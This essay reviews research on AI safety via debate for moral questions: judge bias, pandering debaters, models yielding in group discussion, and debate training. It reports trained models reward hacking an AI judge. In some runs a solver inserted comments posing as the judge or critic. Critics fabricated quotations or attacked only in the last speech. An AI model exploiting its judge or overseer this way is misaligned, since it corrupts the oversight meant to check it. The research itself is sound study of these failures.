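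A belief in this study is therefore a stable answer to a forced choice. A model might give the same answer every time because its developers trained it to sound respectable, and it had no option to answer that a question was evenly balanced. Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak. Several of the examples they print are also easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe and whether to joke about a short shopper's height to amuse some friends.

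### Which side does a debater choose?

In some of the debates and consultancies, a model could choose which side to defend. The researchers told it to convince the judge and described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. If the model put duty above revenge, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side this judge would favour. When the researchers left out the description, the models rarely argued against their beliefs.

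The switching is not surprising, since the models were told to win, but debaters in training would also be trying to win. Under the rules proposed in 2018, each debater picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one. If both pick the answer the judge already believes, nobody argues for the alternative. Expecting an opponent did not reliably reduce switching. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

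We can't tell from the experiment whether pandering works, because the vindictive judge didn't exist. The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than any of the debaters, and it was instructed to be objective.

### Do debaters win more when they believe what they say?

In the simultaneous format, two debaters each wrote three arguments of about 200 words, without seeing the other's argument for that round. Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate with the arguments in both orders. The best debater, o3, won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their beliefs than when they argued against them, and consultants also did better with sides they believed in.

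Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Earlier experiments treated any debater on the wrong side as a liar. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who sincerely believes a falsehood isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth. They therefore count a debater as lying when it argues for something it doesn't believe.

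This definition makes the result less useful for judging answers. A model trained only on the writings of eighteenth-century slave owners might sincerely defend slavery, and might argue for it better than against it. Debate would then reward the model's sincerity, and the judge would reach the wrong verdict. The central claim was meant to help a judge find the truth, but a debater's belief can stand in for truth only if we already have reason to trust that belief.

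The result may also depend little on how well the debaters argued, because the judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was debating. The table gives the average share of verdicts that went to the side the judge chose more often. The last column gives the share expected from a judge who tosses a coin, which is above 50% because one side usually gets more verdicts by chance.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the judge's usual side | Share with coin tosses |
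|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, simultaneous | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In consultancy, each of the four consultants argued both sides of every question, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. The judge instead gave 77.7% of its verdicts to its usual side, so consultants who argued against that side won at most about 45% of the time.

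Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs substantially affected the results, although they didn't measure those beliefs before the debates. The judge probably shared many beliefs with the debaters, since the same company made the judge and one of the debaters. Selecting questions on which four models gave stable answers would also tend to favor questions on which models agree. The researchers were also able to sort the questions by which moral rule the models prioritized, such as obeying the law over keeping a promise.

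The whole advantage debaters have when defending their own beliefs could come from the judge sharing those beliefs. Suppose the judge agrees with a debater on 80% of questions (an invented figure), gives 84.5% of its verdicts to the side it prefers, and ignores how well anyone argues. The debater would then win about 71% of the time when defending its own belief (0.8 × 84.5% + 0.2 × 15.5%) and 29% of the time when arguing against it.

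Another of the study's results fits this explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments, each pair written by a single model on the same question, with one argument for that model's belief and one against it. Without telling it which was which, they asked GPT-5-chat to rate them. It more often rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though models won more often when they argued for the side they believed.

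Carro and colleagues offer a possible explanation from human psychology, that lying takes effort and liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt that this applies to AI. An unpopular position may just need more explaining than a popular one. The debaters' instructions may also have contributed, because they described an imaginary judge who sympathized with the side the model disbelieved. Clear and relevant arguments can still be unsound, and GPT-5-chat rated single arguments instead of whole debates, so these ratings don't prove that the better case lost. They do make it harder to attribute the winners' success to the quality of their arguments.

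A fairer test would compare how often two debaters win when they argue the same side of the same question before the same judge, but only one believes it. Any leaning the judge had toward that side would help both equally. If the believer won more often, sincerity would be giving it an advantage separate from the judge's leaning. Experimenters would need questions on which the debaters disagree, and they would still have to find out separately whose belief was right.

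### Is it better to speak second?

Kovařík and Carey suggested checking whether the result of a debate depends on who speaks last, which can warn of a problem even when the correct answer isn't known. Carro and colleagues ran a version of this check. In their sequential format, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and also had the last word. Each of the six pairs of models held 290 such debates, so second speakers should have won about 145 if order made no difference. They won significantly more than that in every pair except o3 against Gemini.

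The researchers conclude that the judge was biased towards the second speaker, but some of the second speaker's advantage may have come from having the more popular side. The first speaker chose which side to argue, and it often chose the one the imaginary judge would like. The second speaker got the other side, which would often be the one the models believed and the real judge preferred. The two models took turns speaking first, but this doesn't rule that out, because whichever model spoke first also chose its side.

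AI judges can also be too easy to sway. In one set of trials in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), six AI models judged debates about which of two suspects was the culprit. When both sides used ordinary arguments, five of the six models chose correctly. The researchers then had one side exploit a weakness in judges, such as anchoring on an early claim, missing a fallacy, or being impressed by jargon or length. Only 19 of 48 verdicts were right when the side defending the wrong suspect did this, compared with all 48 when the other side did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts may have moved less because it probably already had a view about bribery, whereas these judges had no prior view about the suspects.

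### Questions on which people disagree

A good judge should sometimes decline to name a winner. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges do so on about 900 questions that divide people. They drew the questions from ten datasets in seven categories, including moral dilemmas, social norms, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. In one dilemma, a virus will paralyse four patients unless doctors take bone marrow from another patient, whom the procedure would paralyse. Where a dataset recorded how people had answered, the researchers generally kept a question only if no more than 70% had chosen the same answer.

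The researchers compared three roles for the same model. In the first, it answered the question and could say that the matter was debatable. In the second, it judged two short written answers, either by comparing them side by side or by scoring each separately. In the third, two copies of the model debated for three rounds and another copy judged the debate and could declare a tie. The researchers counted "debatable", ties and equal scores as neutral. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a small Mistral model.

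The models were generally most neutral when they answered for themselves. After a debate, neutrality fell for nearly every model on moral dilemmas, controversial questions, matters of taste, unsolved problems and disputes about what caused an accident. The exceptions were the smaller Llama model on social norms and both Llama models on ambiguous language, which became more neutral after debate. Neutrality fell furthest when a model compared two answers side by side without a debate, so the request for a comparison probably causes some of the drop. How neutral the models were when answering for themselves also depended on the instructions. In an early test, GPT-4o usually took a side unless the researchers listed neutrality as an option.

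Radharapu and colleagues also tried different combinations of debaters and judges, and concluded that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. Their evidence is that each judge's rate of ties hardly changed with the debaters. This shows that a judge was about equally willing to pick a winner whoever debated, but it could still have changed its mind about which side won. Carro and colleagues provide better evidence of fixed opinions because they count how often the judge chose the same side.

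A tie isn't always the right verdict either. One of the questions is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which questions should count as open. Irving and colleagues had proposed rewarding a debater for a justified admission of ignorance, but in this experiment each debater had to defend one of two opposing answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether that reward would have kept the judge from taking sides.

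On questions with recorded human answers, the more decisive AI judges matched the split in human opinion less closely. The original proposal allows developers to save time by replacing human judges with a model. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, that model could therefore pick the same side nearly every time, and the debaters would learn that the other side of an open moral question almost always loses.

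### Do models talk each other round?

Some researchers leave out the judge and let models discuss a dilemma until they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 personal conflicts that had most divided members of the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the poster was at fault or that everybody was. The researchers instructed the models to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree.

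When both models answered at the same time, they usually ended up agreeing. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66.1% of the dilemmas, later on 24.5%, and never on 9.4%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed immediately on 53.6%, later on 29.0%, and never on 17.4%. So the first pair resolved 72% of their initial disagreements through discussion, and the second pair resolved 63%.

Some models changed their verdicts much more often than others. GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28.2%. In 1,000 debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six and Gemini in 412, so nearly all of this pair's later agreements must have come from Gemini adopting GPT-4.1's verdict. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three, initially judging that the poster had done nothing wrong in about 80% of cases, compared with just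 over half for the other two. Because it rarely changed its verdict, the final verdicts would shift towards clearing the poster.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models spoke in turn, which suggests that it hadn't held firm simply because it had the better arguments. When Claude gave its verdict first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, only about 40% of the debates ended in the first round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the tendency to repeat an earlier verdict from the tendency to follow other models. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving it again by 8.3, and each model that had already chosen a verdict in the current round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2. For Claude, the second figure was 1.03, which is practically no effect.

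The researchers also labelled the values that each model appealed to, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When models that initially disagreed reached consensus, the overlap between their values grew by 30 to 60%, compared with 6 to 17% when they did not. A model may have accepted the other's reasons before accepting its verdict, or found matching reasons afterward. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once and warn that newer reasoning models may behave differently.

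Models can also shift together when they have no differences to settle. Keshmirian and colleagues had copies of one model discuss dilemmas for six rounds and then give a private rating. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating for directly harming one person to help many by about 1.8. It had no significant effect when the harm was indirect, such as pulling a lever to divert a trolley. The copies had the same training and no separate information, so they weren't pooling different people's experience or filling gaps in one another's knowledge.

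Keshmirian and colleagues attribute part of the shift to greater impartiality, but their breakdown by model offers little support for this. Five of the six models became significantly more likely to endorse harming some people for the good of others, while endorsement of impartial concern for everyone rose significantly in none and fell in three. Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with worse overall outcomes. Even someone who approved of the groups' verdicts on trolley cases would have reason to worry about how the groups reached them.

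The answer that wins a debate can also depend partly on the characters that researchers assign to the models. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), Liu, Song and colleagues staged debates about 131 dilemmas in personal relationships and varied the debaters' age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. These traits affected the debaters' opening positions and the results, and politics and personality had the most influence. The debaters also tended to become more confident as they argued.

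Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have found a good answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) recommends checking whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement are still present at the end of a discussion. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, for example, experimenters could check whether a fact that counted against the poster was still in the final explanation after Gemini gave in.

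### Have people judged AI debates on moral questions?

No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge debates between AI systems on moral questions and measured whether their judgment improved. The human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* assessed factual claims about COVID-19. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), people assessed debate texts without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them, but the study was about how the texts expressed values, not which moral answers were better.

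The closest experiment is by Shi and colleagues, who had 40 university students explore eight controversial topics, including legal abortion, animal testing and a universal basic income. For four topics, the students used a system in which GPT-4 played several characters, each with a profession and a point of view, who took turns arguing. For the other four, they used a search engine that showed arguments for and against side by side. An eye-tracker recorded what the students read, and they stated their opinion and confidence before and after each topic.

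This was more like a panel discussion than a debate in the AI safety sense. The characters had no reward for winning, nobody gave a verdict, and the students could add, edit or remove speakers. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether the discussions would make people read more views they disagreed with and move further from their original opinion.

The discussions did no better than the search engine at getting people to read opposing arguments or change their opinions. After adjustment for the number of speakers on each side, opposing arguments got 52.4% of reading time in the discussions and 54.5% in the search engine. Opinions barely changed with either system. The researchers scored a change of opinion by multiplying the number of steps it moved on a five-point scale by the person's average confidence. If confidence runs from 1 to 5, one step away from the original opinion at middling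 confidence scores 3. The average scores were 0.40 for the discussions and 0.47 for the search engine. Neither the difference in reading time nor the difference in opinion change was statistically significant.

Students prone to bias otherwise read less of the opposing side, and the evidence that the discussions prevented this is weak. The effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard on either measure of attention, reading time (p = 0.085) or the number of times the eyes settled on the text (p = 0.15).

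How the students chose speakers may matter more. On average, they picked nearly one more character who agreed with them than characters who didn't. Some heard only one side, and the researchers excluded those cases from their main comparison. Students who picked more opponents tended to change their opinions more, either because the opponents persuaded them or because people who invite opponents are already more open to persuasion. A formal debate would guarantee the other side a speaker, but a judge can still ignore that speaker, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done.

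Neither measure would have shown whether a student's moral judgment had improved. Carro and colleagues suggest first measuring human judges' beliefs and biases, then testing whether debate reduces their influence. Experimenters could check for that reduction with the résumé test or planted errors.

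## Does training on debate verdicts reward sound arguments?

In most experiments so far, debaters argued each question once and a judge gave a verdict, but the experimenters did not train the debaters on it. Irving and colleagues meant developers to train on the verdicts, so that a debater who wins becomes more likely to argue the same way next time.

Training on debate verdicts changes how much the judge's mistakes matter. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of debates, but consistent ones don't. Suppose a judge, human or AI, is always too lenient toward arguments that mention a crying child, and 1% of a model's arguments mention one. If developers use debate only to help this judge with single questions, the leniency affects about 1% of cases. If they instead train the model on the verdicts, and mentioning a crying child adds one point to an argument's score, such arguments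 become much more common. The formula for approval-based training multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Under this formula, crying children will appear in 17% of arguments at β = 3 and 80% at β = 6. An opponent could prevent this by pointing out that the child is irrelevant, but only if the judge then lowers the argument's score.

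An early training experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used questions about stories hidden from the judge. The researchers trained a small open model to win debates before an AI judge, and separately trained it as a consultant. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while consultancy training made no difference. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant seemed to quote less and repeated itself more. It had apparently learned what persuaded a particular judge, because its success with one AI judge predicted its success with another less well than the debater's did.

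Over all of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with one consultant. It was right 75% of the time with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, so most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both sides.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger test at Google DeepMind in which nothing was hidden from the judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. The training worked like this:

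1. A model in the role of Alice, the generator, solves a competition mathematics problem.
2. The same model in the role of Bob, the critic, writes a short critique of her solution.
3. A weaker AI judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
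5. The model learns from both roles, but the judge never changes.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the model without Bob, and with rewards from an answer key instead of a judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed close to the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

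Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy the model lost by learning from a judge instead of the answer key. The gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers think it matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterwards.

Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions, written as if they came from the judge or Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, similar to approval-based training with human raters, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

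Alice didn't develop these habits when she had a critic, but Bob picked up some bad ones. The researchers told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. He behaved the same way when they told him to make the strongest case against her. Rewards could also override bad instructions, since Alice learned to solve the problems even when the researchers told her to give wrong answers. Developers therefore can't rely on telling debaters to be honest, because training will teach them whatever the judge rewards.

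The result also depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without this limit, his critiques grew longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that the limit can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. This could be a bigger problem in ethics, where a critic may need more than 150 words to show that a principle about kidney sales would also permit selling votes.

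A weaker judge made Bob's behaviour worse. When the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and kept its explanations under 50 words, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the ordinary judge and no reply, but she also began using capital letters and making accusations.

### Better answers from worse arguments

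The experiment shows that a critic can help a model learn to give right answers, but not that the training rewards sound arguments, because the researchers told the judge to rule on Alice's final answer and scored only that answer themselves. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they mostly don't mind what Bob does as long as Alice's first answer is right, since users will see only that part. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

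Rewarding debaters for their answers rather than their arguments is reasonable in mathematics, where a right answer is useful even if it was poorly defended. It is harder to accept for moral questions, especially for anyone who thinks these have no right answers, only better and worse reasoning.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with an AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in emotive language. In longer debates, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. These results come from a single training run for each set-up.

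The solver can still learn from such a judge if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn three times as much reward on average, so training favours them. On a moral question, the answers that best survive a harsh critic might be those that claim the least. Training would then teach the model to be evasive, and the judge's verdicts alone wouldn't show whether the model had become wiser or only more careful.

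Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) tested a substitute for training that takes less compute. It sampled up to 20 solutions and kept the one the AI judge rated highest. On a small set of programming problems, this selection made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no clear difference, so the critic didn't need to become more persuasive to be useful.

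Good incentives don't guarantee that training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator games, the type of debate in which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for a flaw. Their models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

### Why the answer key matters

Except in the comparison run, Kenton's team used the answer key only to monitor training. Without it, they would have seen the judge's rewards rise, which can happen because solutions improve or because the model gets better at fooling the judge. The table gives an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 70 are right both early and late in training.

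| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Total accepted | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 66 | 0.64 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92 | 0.29 |

The last column gives the researchers' measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right solutions and b wrong ones, and rejects c right ones and d wrong ones, the coefficient is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)). The researchers counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking. A developer with no answer key would see only the total rise from 66 to 92 and would probably take it as a good sign.

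Researchers can also use the answer key to decide when to stop training. In the runs without a critic, the best version of the model came from partway through training, and researchers could identify it only by using the key. A method that keeps accuracy steady is therefore most useful where no key exists, but without a key no one can directly confirm that accuracy is holding steady.

On a moral question, developers could still catch some kinds of exploitation by reading the transcripts, such as Alice impersonating the judge or Bob writing in all capitals. But if the judge gave no weight to the happiness of refugees, Alice would learn to leave them out of debates about housing, and Bob would learn that speaking up for them doesn't help him win. Rewards would rise and the debates would stay polite, so a developer who shared the judge's prejudice would find nothing wrong.

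A model that learns to appeal to a moral prejudice in debates about housing might also do so in debates about healthcare or schools. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

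Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that on tasks without an answer key, the verdicts of a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in training could stand in for the correct answers. Such a judge could expose tricks that work only on weaker models. It would miss any bias it shares with the judge used in training, and models trained on similar text probably share many moral biases. Developers could also run the résumé test at intervals during training. If the gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names grew, they would know that the debaters were making a bias worse. But such tests can only reveal biases that somebody has thought to look for.

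### When does a critic make the reward more accurate?

Developers can check whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts before training on them, at least for tasks with known answers. Elasky and colleagues ran their experiments on programming and logic puzzles with this use in mind, though they did no training. When the critic helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the AI judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little effect on the share of right solutions that it rejected. Accepting wrong solutions is the more important error to reduce for training, because a model rewarded for a bad answer learns to give more like it, whereas failing to reward a good answer mainly slows the model's progress.

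In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics as a subject. The critic now helped in five of eight combinations of subject and model pair, raising the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

The judges also often seemed to be just agreeing with the critic. In one judge-critic pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which may explain some of the difference. Some judges also became less careful when they had a critic. One worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one, and the critic didn't improve its verdicts.

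A judge that copies a good critic will give good verdicts on puzzles. If it also copied the critic on moral questions, training on its verdicts would teach the model the critic's moral opinions. The critic and the judge in these experiments always came from the same family of models, so they may also have had the same blind spots.

### Can a jury correct a biased judge?

Replacing the AI judge with people would introduce human weaknesses. In an experiment with 369 participants, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that the way one side presented its case shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. A shift of this size would consistently reward debaters for presentation during training.

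In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer a debate towards the human judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. This helps if the judges' errors are fairly unrelated, but pooling their votes can make a shared bias worse.

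The arithmetic comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose 11 judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. The chance that exactly k are right is C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. Adding this up for k = 6 to 11 gives the chance that the majority is right. The first two columns of figures below use this formula. In the last column, judges are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, so their average accuracy is also 60%.

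| Number of jurors | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Right 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 54% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | About 50% |

The jurors in the first and last columns are equally reliable on average, but a bigger jury helps only in the first. In the last column, the majority vote of 11 jurors is almost always right on the easy questions but right only 8% of the time on the misleading ones. The same questions mislead all the jurors, so they can't correct one another.

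Keeping jurors apart doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes, because they still share evidence, concepts and ways of thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. In one version of the theorem, a very large jury's accuracy can't exceed the share of cases in which these common influences point towards the truth, plus half the share in which they are neutral. In a debate, the transcript written by the debaters is one of the strongest common influences.

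Suppose training teaches the debaters to exploit the jurors' shared bias, so that 70% of questions are misleading instead of 50%. A single juror's accuracy would fall from 60% to 48%, and that of a jury of 11 from 54% to 35%. The jury's disadvantage relative to a single juror would grow from 6 to 13 percentage points.

A jury still offers some protection against individual quirks. An argument that appeals to one juror's dislike of hospitals may win that juror's vote, but it needs five more to win the debate. But moral prejudices are often widespread, and appeals to widespread prejudices win more votes, so training will favour those appeals.

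Asking one judge many times doesn't help with this problem. The eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' experiment made the reward less noisy, but all eight came from the same model with the same weaknesses.

Even different AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The paper's formula for how correlation limits the benefit of adding judges implies that K equally good judges are worth about K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, 11 judges are worth fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best AI judge beat the whole panel, because the majority vote diluted its verdicts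 with weaker and largely redundant ones.

The theorem also assumes that each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the jury votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't require moral realism, because a moral standard that a society has already constructed could supply the answer. But if the right verdict is whatever each juror would accept in reflective equilibrium, 11 jurors may have 11 different standards, and it is unclear what would make the majority's verdict correct.

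### Choosing and training the judges

Carro and colleagues quote a trial lawyers' maxim, "The case is won or lost in jury selection," and the same could be true of training on debate verdicts. If debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, as Irving and Askell suspected, developers need judges who are each good enough and who make different errors. Both are hard to establish for moral questions. *SLMJury* points out that assembling judges with different errors requires knowing which questions each gets wrong, and developers don't have this information when they deploy a system.

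One substitute is to choose judges who start out disagreeing. For debates about kidney sales, developers could recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents and reward a debater only for winning a majority in both groups. Arguments that merely flatter one side would then earn nothing. But this might favour bland compromises, and it wouldn't remove a prejudice that both groups share.

Another dispute is over who should be eligible for the jury. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that researchers have used the jury theorem to discuss whether the people affected by AI or experts on ethics should decide which values it follows. People who have sold a kidney may know things about the pressure on sellers that a philosopher would miss, while a philosopher may be quicker to notice that an argument proves too much. A mixed jury could have both advantages. But some of those affected, such as animals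 and people not yet born, can't serve on any jury, and everyone who can might share a bias against them.

Jurors could also talk before they vote. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, discussion gives each juror more information and points of view to draw on, but it also makes the jurors more alike, so their votes are less independent. If a debater has misled the most persuasive juror, discussion may spread the mistake.

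Training has reduced some simple faults in judges. In the early experiment on hidden stories, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Training it on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies made it more accurate and its confidence more realistic. A judge trained on people's moral verdicts could also learn their prejudices.

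*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests that human judges borrow checklists and scoring criteria from courts and debating competitions. Judges would assess the evidence, the logic and each side's replies before giving a verdict. Developers could teach them to assess evidence and logic with practice cases that have known answers. But in a debate about kidney sales, developers have no such cases to teach a judge how to weigh the pressure on a poor seller against the patient's life, so on that point the debaters would still learn from whatever the judge already believed.
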